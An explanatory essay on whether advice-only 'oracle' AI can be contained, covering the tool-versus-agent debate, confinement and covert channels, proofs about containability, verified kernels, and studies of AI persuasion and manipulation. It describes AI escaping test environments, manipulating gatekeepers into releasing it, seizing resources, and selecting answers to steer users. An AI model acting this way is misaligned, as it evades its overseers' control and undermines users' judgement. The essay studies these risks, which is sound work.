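# Whether an AI that only gives advice can be kept from acting on the world, and whether it needs a model of itself

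## Advisers, tools and agents: the terms and the three questions

An advisory AI, or oracle, is an AI system whose only intended output is answers, forecasts or recommendations. Examples include a search engine and a program that estimates tomorrow's demand for electricity. A person reads the output and decides what to do. The system itself doesn't open valves or spend money, so people who worry about very capable AI have repeatedly proposed building a machine that only answers questions. The name "oracle" came from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the early debate took place.

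### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) distinguishes oracles from two other kinds of system, genies and sovereigns. *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace's 2014 reading guide to the book, defines all three. An oracle only answers questions. A genie carries out a high-level command and then waits for another. A sovereign acts autonomously in the world, in pursuit of objectives that may be very long-range. If a city were losing too much water, an oracle would list the pipes to replace. A genie would order the pipes, have them laid and then stop. A sovereign in charge of the water supply might decide to replace the pipes without being asked.

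"Oracle", "genie" and "sovereign" describe what a system may do and how often a person has a say, while "tool" and "agent" describe how it arrives at its output. An agent selects its outputs for the outcomes they bring about, while a tool computes a result and presents it without selecting for outcomes. Grace similarly classified systems on two axes, human oversight and goal-directedness. An oracle can therefore be a tool, or it can be an agent whose only means of action is its answers. Most of the worry about advisory AI concerns oracles that are agents, because they choose their answers for the effects those answers will have.

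Bostrom also observed that each type can stand in for the others. Someone who asks an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follows them gets roughly what a genie would have delivered. The types differ more in the precautions they allow than in what they make possible. Operators can isolate an oracle far more thoroughly than a genie, which must act on the world to be useful. Even so, Bostrom did not consider the oracle clearly the safest type, because it could give great power to whoever asks the questions.

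A route planner scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. Its output makes it an adviser, and the way it works makes it a tool. A GPS driving assistant is also an adviser, because the driver still turns the wheel. One commenter on Grace's guide filed such assistants under genies, alongside industrial robots, presumably because the user names a destination and the device then issues one instruction after another. If the same route-finding code sent its result straight to the steering of a self-driving car, it would no longer be an adviser.

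A chess engine is harder to classify. It searches for moves that lead to winning board positions. Because it selects its outputs for their outcomes, it is an agent within the game. But its search does not represent the player or the prize money, so it cannot choose a move for its effect on either. Whether a system counts as an agent therefore depends on which outcomes we consider, and for safety, the outcomes that matter are those in the world outside the program.

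A medical chatbot's text alone does not settle the matter, because two chatbots trained in different ways might give identical answers to most questions. Developers might train one only to match the answers of experienced physicians, in which case what patients do next plays no part in shaping its replies. They might train the other on whether patients took the recommended drug or came back to the app, which favours whatever wording gets those results, accurate or not.

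A chatbot that can run code is no longer just an adviser. A scaffold, which is ordinary program code around the model, decides when to call the model and what to do with its output. It can execute the chatbot's text as a command, which might delete a file or send a request to another computer. The system is a genie if it halts after each task, and it becomes more like a sovereign as its mandate grows longer and vaguer. The underlying model may be the same one that only talks when it has no scaffold.

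### From the boxed oracle to AI services

The main early paper on the subject is *Thinking inside the box*, by Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012). They saw no strong reason to treat human-level intelligence as an upper limit. A system well above that level would have great power over the future and might use it to pursue flawed goals, and giving an AI the right goals had, in general, proved harder than expected. So they examined a restricted case, an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions.

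Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that the oracle runs on bounded hardware, so its keepers have a definite object to enclose; that they can reset it, so it need not carry memories or plans from one question to the next; and that its background knowledge sits in a read-only store, which it can consult but not alter. Even with these assumptions, they concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous. In a follow-up, Armstrong (2013) called oracles "strictly safer" than general AIs but "not particularly safe", because people can fall for traps and manipulation or become dependent on the answers.

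Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought this whole discussion had overlooked how software ordinarily works. He made the argument in a 2012 critique of the Singularity Institute, a research group that aimed to build AI with goals compatible with human interests. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a forum post, reproduces it. Karnofsky wrote that the oracle in the existing literature was an agent, either trapped in a box or carefully designed to want to be helpful. Google Maps, an example of ordinary software, does not fit either description.

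Karnofsky described two programs that both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a fixed set of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, including A's likely intermediate effects and the other actions that score well, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows, they can write the summary step and leave out the execution. A tool might misinterpret a question and rank the wrong option first, but it has no goal that deceiving anyone would serve. Some critics had objected that a tool would need to gather data itself. Karnofsky answered that it takes D as given and can report in its output when more data would help.

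Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute replied the same year, and much of the reply concerned the word "summarise". To make a general planner summarise, a programmer would have to write something like an instruction to model the user, predict how closely the user's beliefs would match reality after each possible explanation, and output the explanation that gives the closest match. Such a program selects its output for its effect on a person, so the step is less harmless than it sounds in English. Grading explanations by how good the eventual outcome is would be worse, since a false statement can lead a user to an outcome that the program scores highly. Users also cannot always check the work, since a chess computer's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of continuations. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval, giving the example of a car that applies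 stability control without the driver's approval.

In an older argument, summarised on LessWrong, Yudkowsky goes further and claims that every oracle is agent-like. He reasons that few of a system's possible beliefs are correct, so some process must select the correct ones, and that process in effect has correct belief as its goal. More computing power would serve that goal, so an oracle might seize resources to answer better. Karnofsky found the argument vague. Its weak point is the step from selecting correct answers to acting on the world to get more of them. A pocket calculator selects correct answers but has no tendency to act on the world to get more, and researchers have since built formal accounts of agency to work out when selecting answers does lead to such action.

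The systems that followed matched each side's description only in part. In a route planner, programmers write the display by hand, so Karnofsky's separation holds. In a large language model, a network trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, one learned process generates both the answer and its explanation. This lack of separation favours Yudkowsky. But these models gained very broad abilities without anyone giving them a central quantity to maximise, which is closer to what Karnofsky expected.

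Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) later offered an alternative to choosing between a single powerful oracle and a single powerful agent. It described advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each with a bounded task, in which agents are just one class of product. A translation service, for example, benefits from knowing about history, chemistry and psychology, but its task is only to turn one text into another. Drexler argued that even superhuman knowledge of the world need not, in itself, lead such a system to behave strategically. The essay *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (2025) returned to the theme, arguing that every intelligence people had known before AI came from biological evolution, and that intuitions based on those cases can mislead.

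Drexler did not regard advisers as harmless. Oracles inevitably affect the world through what their clients do, which can blur the line between oracle and agent. Whether an adviser gains from manipulating its client depends on how developers optimise the advice. Let p be the chance that the client follows the advice, V₁ the value of the result if the client does, and V₀ the value if not. Advice optimised for results maximises pV₁ + (1 − p)V₀, so whenever V₁ is larger than V₀, more persuasive wording raises the score. Advice optimised for results *given* that the client accepts it maximises V₁ alone, so manipulating the client into accepting it does not raise the score. Drexler also warned that the most popular adviser on the market may be the most seductive one.

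### Training, reward and honest forecasts

Much of the argument about advisory AI depends on how developers make these systems. During training, an algorithm adjusts a model's internal numbers, its parameters, until its outputs score well. During deployment, people use the finished model, often with the parameters frozen so that it learns nothing lasting from use. Reward is a score that the training algorithm assigns to an output or a series of outputs, and the adjustments make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The finished model does not necessarily seek reward. A world model is whatever inside a system allows it to predict what leads to what, whether programmers wrote it explicitly or it formed across millions of parameters during training.

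Two ideas from probability also recur. A Bayesian posterior is the probability of a hypothesis H after one has taken evidence E into account:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose that 1 pump in 100 is about to fail, and that an alarm sounds for 90 per cent of failing pumps and 5 per cent of healthy ones. When the alarm sounds, the probability that the pump is failing rises from 1 per cent to 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or about 15 per cent, so the pump is still probably healthy.

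A proper scoring rule is a way of grading forecasts under which reporting one's true expectation earns the best expected score, provided the report does not affect the outcome. Squared error is the standard example. A forecaster who believes that an event has probability p, and reports q, pays a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

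The report q appears only in the term (q − p)², which is zero when q equals p. For the pump, an honest report of 0.15 has an expected penalty of about 0.13, while a report of 0.5 has one of 0.25. But if the report can change p, then p(1 − p) is no longer fixed, and a forecaster can lower the expected penalty by making the outcome more predictable as well as by reporting p more accurately.

### Three routes into the world

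In 2024 people could still sort AI products by type. An article in Quillette (2024) listed ChatGPT as an oracle and OpenAI's custom GPTs, versions of the chatbot that could "act", as genies. By late 2026 the leading models fill both roles. The same model answers questions in a chat window and, inside a scaffold, writes and runs software for hours. "Advisory" now mostly describes how someone deploys a model. Training a model to succeed at long tasks also shapes the parameters that later produce its advice.

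An adviser can affect the world by three routes, and blocking one may leave the others open. The most literal route is through the computer it runs on, which draws power, occupies memory and is usually connected to a network. Containment means preventing a system from affecting anything outside it except through permitted outputs. This is largely an engineering problem, but computer scientists have also proved limits on what anyone can guarantee.

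An adviser can also affect the world through the people who follow its advice. If someone carries out a plan that meets the letter of the request but not its purpose, the damage is the same as if a machine had carried it out. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay on the pressure to turn tools into agents, lists a subtler possibility, that an oracle's responses might steer users towards easy and useless questions. Disconnecting the AI from the network does not prevent either problem, because both arise through the people who read its answers.

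The remaining route is prediction. A forecast of a fuel shortage can cause one by sending drivers to the pumps, even if the forecaster is honest, aims only for accuracy and recommends nothing. Unlike with ordinary advice, the public's reaction changes whether the forecast is right, so training that rewards accuracy can also reward influence.

These routes clarify what it means to keep an advisory AI from acting on the physical world. An adviser with no effect at all would be useless, so the question is whether it can be limited to affecting the world only through people who understand its answers and freely choose to act on them.

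Another question is whether an adviser needs a self-model, meaning some representation of itself, to work out what people want. This bears on whether it can be kept from acting on the world, because a system that represents its own answers as causes has part of what it would need to choose them for their effects. If understanding people requires that kind of self-model, the most helpful advisers may also be the hardest to restrict to giving advice.

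The third question is what the answers to the first two mean for power grids, water systems, transport and other critical infrastructure. In these systems, an AI's recommendation may go to an operator who has only seconds to accept or reject it, or directly to the equipment.

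## Containing the machine: isolation, hidden channels and the limits of proof

The most direct way an AI adviser could act on the world is through the computer it runs on. Computer scientists were trying to stop programs from doing this decades before anyone proposed an oracle, because people wanted to run untrusted software on private data. *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) gave the problem its classic form. A customer gives confidential data to a program owned by someone else, who may want that data. The confinement problem is how to constrain the program while it runs so that it cannot transmit information to any program except its caller.

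Lampson wanted to protect secrets, whereas people who contain an AI want to prevent effects. The two aims are close because if something outside the machine turns out differently depending on what a program does, an observer can learn from it what the program did. Closing every channel out of the machine would therefore prevent every effect too. But a single leak from a contained AI may have no consequences, since there may be nobody listening, whereas in Lampson's case an owner is waiting for the data.

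### Legitimate, storage and covert channels

Lampson identified three kinds of path by which information can leave a program, including legitimate channels and storage channels. A legitimate channel is an output the program has to produce. Lampson's example is the bill for the program's services, since the exact amount could encode something about the customer's data. Similarly, a translator's per-page invoice reveals the length of the document. A storage channel is any place where one program can write and another can later read, like the margins of a library book, where one reader's notes reach the next.

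A covert channel is a path that carries information out of a system although nobody meant it to. Someone in the shower can tell from a sudden change in temperature that a housemate has turned on the kitchen tap. Similarly, when one program on a shared computer does heavy work, the others slow down. This is an example of a timing channel, which Shmatikov's lecture slides, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*, describe as transmitting information by when something happens rather than by what happens.

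Lampson's strictest rule, total isolation, forbids a confined program from calling any other program. Lampson considered it sufficient but "quite impractical", because even reading a file or taking turns on the processor involves the supervisor, the part of the operating system that shares out the machine. The customer therefore has to trust the supervisor. Someone also has to find all the channels before closing them, and Lampson doubted that any rigorous method could find them all in even a moderately complex system.

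Lampson proposed that the caller determine everything that goes into the remaining legitimate and covert channels, a principle he called masking. For example, a customer could calculate the bill from published prices, and the owner could accept or reject it. The supervisor could hide variations in workload by slowing the program down or generating meaningless disk activity, though this may use a lot of computing resources. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 paper that storage and legitimate channels could be closed with little loss of efficiency, but that closing covert channels would reduce performance unreasonably.

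The easier option is to limit how much information a covert channel can carry. That suits a customer worried about losing a whole database. But Schroeder de Witt (2026) points out in *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* that limiting how much information leaks does not necessarily limit the harm when the communicating programs are capable agents.

Lampson also required a confined program to keep no memory between calls. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an oracle's keepers can reset it, which serves a similar purpose.

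### What disconnection removes and what it leaves

*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) examines containment for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities. It defines containment as preventing an AGI from tampering with its environment without authorisation and preserving the integrity of people's observations of it during testing. The second requirement, which goes beyond Lampson's problem, matters because developers may release a system on the basis of meaningless results if it can alter the record of its own tests.

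Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy worried that earlier proposals were too burdensome for competing projects. They argued that lighter measures could still reduce the risk, and that developers should build them into their usual methods early, before the measures had to work the first time. *Stovepiping and Malicious Software*, a 2018 review that also covers their 2017 follow-up, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, describes the function of containment as controlling what passes between an AI and people, and so treats the human user as part of the boundary.

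Software on a computer disconnected from all networks cannot send requests to other machines, copy files to them or receive commands from a distance, so most errors affect only that computer. But the computer still draws power and gives off heat. Other programs may share its processor and memory, and technicians still carry in updates and data. It also needs a screen or a printer for people to use it.

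Isolation also makes an adviser less useful. A system that forecasts tomorrow's electricity demand needs today's weather readings, and each delivery of data is another path to check. The leading chatbots serve people over the internet, so disconnecting them completely would end the service. An operator could even put the computer in a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, and ask it nothing, but that would give up the benefits along with the risks.

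In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The European Commission asked both companies for information in October and was assessing their replies in early December. Formal investigations were reportedly possible that month. These incidents are evidence about the test environments companies actually build for agents, but weaker evidence about how well anyone could isolate a system that only answers questions.

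### The argument from the halting problem

Instead of building a barrier around a program, its operators might inspect the program first and run it only if it is harmless. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argued that no procedure can do this reliably for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than the best human minds in practically every field. They call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting on the world whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and allows it to act otherwise. The argument has six steps:

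1. To contain a program R with input D in this sense, one needs a procedure, Harm(R, D), that always finishes and correctly determines whether running R on D will harm people.
2. A superintelligent machine could simulate any program on any input, so the procedure has to be correct for all of them.
3. For any program T and input I, a programmer can write a further program, HaltHarm, that first runs T on I and then, if T ever finishes, does something harmful.
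4. Running T harms nobody, because it is a calculation cut off from the outside world. HaltHarm is therefore harmful exactly when T finishes.
5. Applying Harm to HaltHarm would then reveal whether T finishes on I, for every possible T and I.
6. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every program and input. Harm therefore cannot exist, and containment in this sense is impossible to compute.

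The question in step 6 is the halting problem, which has no general solution. Suppose a procedure correctly predicted, for every program, whether it would finish. A programmer could then write a program that applies the procedure to its own code, then runs forever if the prediction is that it will finish and stops if the prediction is that it won't. The prediction would be wrong either way, so no such procedure can exist.

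A harmless-looking program can pose the same difficulty. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds a number that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture, which nobody has proved or refuted, is true. Testing has found no counterexample up to 4 × 10¹⁸, but that cannot settle the question.

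The mathematics is sound, but it concerns predicting what a program will do, which a barrier doesn't require. In Lampson's confinement, a supervisor restricts any program as it runs, whatever the program would otherwise have done. Step 4 even assumes that a calculation cut off from the world is harmless. The theorem therefore rules out perfect prediction but leaves open whether engineers can build a secure barrier.

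### Chosen programs, cautious checks and proofs

One objection is that nobody needs to judge every program. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, yet Pythagoras' theorem has a proof. Engineers likewise reason successfully about particular programs every day.

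Alfonseca and co-authors had anticipated this in step 2, where they argued that if a superintelligence can run any program, judging that one machine means judging all programs. CSER answered that developers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper can also work through any program, but only does so for a reason. Alfonseca and colleagues maintained that restricted programs would be useless against problems like epidemics and climate change. They did not prove this, and it does not follow from the difficulty of those problems. A system could help plan a vaccination campaign without being able to run every program someone might write.

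CSER's reply does not make the practical task easy. CSER concedes that some programs are too complicated to predict, and a language model with billions of parameters is likely to be one of them. The theorems also treat harm as a single specified operation, such as opening the safe, but bad advice can take many forms, so there is no exact definition of harm to check the model against.

Another response is to reject whatever one cannot judge. Pérez-Acle made this precise. Let P be the set of programs that the rules permit, and let O be the smaller set that a gatekeeper is obliged to admit. The gatekeeper then needs only some checkable set A that satisfies

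O ⊆ A ⊆ P.

A contains only permitted programs, including every program that must get in. It may leave out other harmless programs. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, works this way and admits only programs it can prove safe.

Alfonseca and colleagues had conceded that approximate solutions exist, with an error rate that can be very small but never zero. A cautious check can err only by rejecting safe programs, never by admitting dangerous ones, but the more safe programs it rejects, the less useful it is. Pérez-Acle tested the crudest rule, admitting only machines that contain no forbidden operation, on every miniature machine of a given size. It admitted 71.9 per cent of the safe machines with three internal states, but only 47.3 per cent of those with five.

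A gatekeeper can also run only programs that come with a proof of safety. The programmer has to find the proof, which may not be a mechanical task, but the gatekeeper can check it mechanically. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, proposed a similar approach for AI, in which developers would build systems from a finite set of operations already proved acceptable and guarantee that each system always stops.

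Some safe programs will always lack a proof that a given checker accepts. Suppose that a program searches for an acceptable proof that it will never open a safe, and opens the safe if and only if it finds one. A checker that never makes a mistake cannot accept such a proof, because the program would then open the safe. The safe therefore stays shut, and the program is harmless but can't be certified. This seems a minor loss, since hardly anyone needs to run that program.

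### What survives

The theorems from 2025 and 2026 mostly keep the impossibility result and work out where it applies. Pérez-Acle asked which requirements finite evidence can settle when a program may run for an unlimited time, and what changes when it may run for only T steps.

| Requirement | Can evidence confirm every violation? | Can evidence confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| The program never performs a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
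| Its published output never depends on a secret | No | No |
| It eventually answers every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but the check can take about T steps |

The second row is directly relevant to Lampson's problem. Two outputs that have agreed so far may differ later, and an output that has stopped looks the same as a slow one. So no general procedure can confirm every leak or every absence of a leak.

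With a time limit, each question can be answered by running the program in isolation for the permitted time. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program could run a faster checker on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the checker predicted. The most dependable option is therefore to run the program inside a barrier that blocks the forbidden operation if the program attempts it, which is close to Lampson's approach.

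These worst cases are rare among programs that nobody designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6 per cent were unsafe. Among the longest programs, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2 per cent of the unsafe ones, but a test of 64 steps missed only two unsafe programs in the whole set, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none. The random programs had no purpose, so they are poor evidence about code from a system that selects its outputs to get past a check. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016), an earlier version of the containment argument, granted that people run billions of programs without formal guarantees and come to no harm, but questioned whether that confidence would carry over to a superintelligence.

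Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, reached a similar result for AI agents. No general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave. Nayebi argued that if the check covers only a limited number of steps, the computation it needs grows manageably with the length of the agent's description, even when the check must guarantee zero probability of misbehaviour within those steps. This claim seems too strong for agents that make random choices. An agent might guess a long password and misbehave only if the guess is right, and a feasible number of trial runs would almost certainly miss that misbehaviour. Trial runs can support the weaker conclusion that misbehaviour is rare.

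*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) argues that building only finite machines that always stop would not remove the difficulty. An exhaustive check of such a machine is possible in principle but may take far too long, and no general method can establish that a certificate will still hold after the machine modifies itself. An adviser with frozen parameters avoids the second problem as long as its developers don't change it, but an exhaustive check may still take too long.

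### A kernel with a proof

Lampson's scheme depended on a supervisor that customers could trust, but in 1973 Lampson could only argue that one was possible. Forty years later, *seL4* (Murray, Matichuk and colleagues, 2013) supplied a proof for a real one, the seL4 microkernel. A microkernel is the small core of an operating system that controls the hardware and divides it among programs. A computer checked every step of the proof, which covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code. Earlier proofs of this kind had not applied to a kernel's actual code.

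They proved a form of noninterference. An administrator divides the programs into partitions and specifies which partitions may send information to which others. Programs in one partition then cannot affect what another partition can observe, except along the permitted paths. In slides on the proof, NICTA (2013), the Australian research organisation behind it, gave the example of a computer on which information from the internet can reach a partition for work only through a malware filter.

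The slides also allow general computation inside the partitions. The halting problem is no obstacle to this, because Murray and colleagues proved something about one chosen program, the kernel. The kernel constrains every program inside it in the same way, so it doesn't have to predict what any of them will do. An AI could in principle run in one of the partitions, and the guarantee would hold even if nobody understood the AI's parameters.

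The proof in *seL4* (2013), however, assumes that the compiler, assembly code, hardware and boot code are all correct. While working on it, the researchers found no information-flow problem that required a change to the kernel's code, but they had to forbid several features between partitions. Some of these were not obvious, according to *seL4*. For instance, deleting an access right could have an effect that another partition could notice.

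The proof also leaves out timing channels because, as *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019) explains, the verification "has no concept of time". If one partition uses the processor's shared memory heavily and slows another down, the proof does not represent the delay. *Time Protection* (2018) accordingly treated isolating programs in memory as a solved problem and isolating them in time as an open one.

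Later work has tried to close this gap. *Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (2023) builds on a version of the kernel that gives each partition a fixed slice of time in strict rotation, so that a busy partition cannot take time from the others. The processor must also provide a way for the kernel to clear or divide whatever the partitions share, so the approach depends partly on chip makers.

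Even with these gaps, seL4 is strong evidence that engineers can close important channels with certainty. Trustworthy Systems' *Verified information flow security* reports that by 2014 the group was working with an Australian defence research body, using the work to build a device that connects separate security domains. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) brings similar guarantees to a scaffold for language models. It uses the proof checker Lean to prove a noninterference theorem for the interpreter that calls the model. The theorem covers every program in the paper's language, including agents that write and run code. Again the proof concerns the ordinary code around the model, which is far easier to reason about than the model itself.

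A computer with a proved kernel, no network connection and no timing channels would still have to display its answer. Lampson's masking principle fails here because it requires the caller to determine what goes into every legitimate channel. A caller can do that for a bill by calculating it in advance, but anyone who could calculate an oracle's answer in advance would have no reason to ask for it. Operators can shorten the answer, even to a single yes or no, but they cannot determine what it will be. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who considered a truly leakproof system impossible or at least pointless. It would be pointless for an adviser, because the answer has to reach someone who may act on it.

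## How an adviser acts through the people who follow it

An engineer can still refuse when an isolated adviser recommends closing a valve. How much protection this provides depends on how the recommendation influenced the engineer's judgement.

### Informing, persuading and manipulating

An adviser informs people when it gives them what they need to judge a question, without choosing the content to lead them to a particular conclusion. It persuades them when it aims at a particular conclusion but offers reasons they can examine and reject. It manipulates them when it brings about a conclusion or an action by bypassing or undermining their judgement. In *Manipulation in politics*, Noggle (2021) describes manipulation as a form of power and says that distinguishing it from persuasion, coercion and physical force is both important and difficult.

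Philosophers disagree about what makes influence manipulative. According to *Interpersonal Manipulation*, the most influential account treats it as a kind of trickery: the manipulator tries to get someone to believe, want or feel something the manipulator considers unwarranted. Inventing a deadline to hurry a buyer is a clear example. Nagging fits less well because it tricks nobody, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists it among the everyday tactics one could reasonably call manipulation. An adviser that repeated a recommendation until a tired operator gave in would be doing something similar.

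A true answer can also mislead. Suppose an operator asks whether a pump can run overnight. The pump has run for a year without a fault, but its bearing has been getting hotter for a week. If the adviser reports only the first fact, the operator will probably draw a conclusion that the full evidence does not support. Every useful answer leaves something out, and even a good adviser selects facts for their effect, but it selects them so that the operator understands the risk. One way to test whether a system does this is to hold the evidence fixed and change which action its training rewards. If the reported facts change too, the system is selecting them to promote that action rather than to help the operator understand the risk.

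An omission that leads to the truth is harder to judge. A doctor might leave out a very rare side effect so that a nervous patient correctly concludes that a vaccine is worth having. Some philosophers still count this as manipulation, and as wrong, because the doctor has decided for the patient which information matters. Context also matters, because a barrister who presents one side of a case misleads nobody who knows how courts work, but people who consult an adviser usually expect to hear both sides.

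A further problem with AI is that nobody knows whether a language model intends anything. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) therefore separates intent from three other aspects of manipulation: incentives, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives without settling what the system intends, although a system may not do what it has an incentive to do. Similarly, in experiments on public policy, finance and health, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures how readily a model uses manipulative techniques separately from whether those techniques change what people believe or do.

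### Is advice a form of action?

The argument that advising is already a way of acting on the world has four steps:

1. People ask for advice in order to act on it.
2. Different answers lead them to act differently, at least some of the time.
3. Different actions have different outcomes.
4. A system that chooses among answers therefore also chooses among outcomes.

Step 1 holds for most requests, though people also ask questions out of curiosity. Step 2 needs to be tested by experiment. Step 4 could mean only that the answer helps to determine the outcome, as a thermometer reading does, or it could mean that the system picks its answer because of the outcome, which would make it an agent. The first three steps support only the weaker meaning, and the stronger one needs a further premise about how developers trained the system or what they built around it.

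A common reply is that influence is the whole purpose of advice and only steering is a fault. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) make this idea more precise in *Who's in Charge?*, a study from the AI company Anthropic. They consider people disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about it are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. Changing one's behaviour, deferring to someone else's judgement, or losing the ability to navigate by the stars after getting GPS does not in itself count as disempowerment.

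An adviser's influence is not automatically objectionable, but advice can have faults other than steering people. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger et al., 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced table salt with sodium bromide for three months. He came to hospital believing that a neighbour was poisoning him, began to hallucinate, and spent three weeks there recovering from bromide poisoning.

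The doctors never saw his conversation. When they asked an older version of ChatGPT what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so the man may have received a true answer to a question he meant differently. There is no sign that the system was steering him. He was harmed because he acted on an answer that lacked necessary context.

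### How often people follow personal advice

The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested step 2 directly in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025). The researchers recruited a representative sample of 2,302 British residents for a 20-minute conversation with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 per cent of those who had discussed a personal issue said they had followed the advice.

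Chatbots give suggestions even in casual conversation, and 59.5 per cent of the control group, who had talked about hobbies, also reported following them. The difference between the groups is therefore about 16 percentage points. More worryingly, people were not much more careful when more was at stake. Over 60 per cent reported following advice that the researchers' software rated as high-stakes, and 62 per cent did so for problems they considered very severe themselves.

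Nobody checked these reports against what participants did. Some participants may also have followed advice to do things they already planned to do, such as exercise more, so the rate of following may overstate the advice's influence. The researchers also screened out potentially harmful replies, which made up 0.09 per cent of the model's messages. At follow-up, people who had received advice reported no better well-being than those who had talked about hobbies.

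*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which people seldom adopted moral advice from an AI when its justification was poor. In the paper's own study, conducted at Google DeepMind, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model on five consecutive days. One version of the model had no personal information, another had summaries of the earlier conversations, and a third had the participant's answers to a survey. Repeated use changed how competent, useful and close the AI seemed more than personalisation did. Trials of a single conversation may therefore be poor predictors of how people respond to an adviser they consult every day, such as one in a control room, where operators also have a known tendency to defer to automation.

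### What the persuasion experiments measured

The best-known early evidence on whether an AI could persuade a person to release it came from role-play. From 2002 onwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky played a confined AI in text conversations with people who played its gatekeeper, and the gatekeepers agreed to release it in three of five games. Five games are too few to estimate how often this would happen, and the players did not publish their conversations, so nobody else can check why the gatekeepers gave in. The gatekeepers had also volunteered, the persuader was human, and releasing an imaginary AI endangers no one. At most, the games show that some people agreed to release the AI after being confident they would refuse.

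Later experiments are far larger and have control groups. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved opinions by almost 12 points relative to the control group. A month after the first of the study's three experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's effect remained.

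A model's persuasiveness depended less on its size than on how people trained and instructed it. A tenfold increase in the computing power used for training was associated with a gain of about 1.6 points. Models had an effect of 8.3 points when simply told to be persuasive, and 10.6 points when told to concentrate on facts and evidence. But the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

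One of these methods shows that a small addition can turn an adviser into an agent. The researchers trained a second model to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At each turn, the system generated at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to about 9, matching a much larger commercial model. The model that wrote the replies had not changed, but the system now chose replies for their effect on a person. Inspecting the model alone would not reveal this, because the selection happens in the scaffold.

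Researchers have also disagreed about how much personalisation adds to AI's persuasiveness. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Salvi and colleagues had 820 people debate either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had personal information about its opponent, the odds that the opponent ended up agreeing with it more were 81.7 per cent higher than in debates between people. An increase of that size would raise a 50 per cent chance to about 64 per cent. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from 26 to 161 per cent. In the much larger 2025 experiments, personalisation never added more than one point, so it is unlikely to be the main source of AI's persuasiveness.

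By 2026, AI was outperforming people who persuade for a living. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000. The AI systems still moved opinions 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed the assigned position, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent across the groups of human persuaders.

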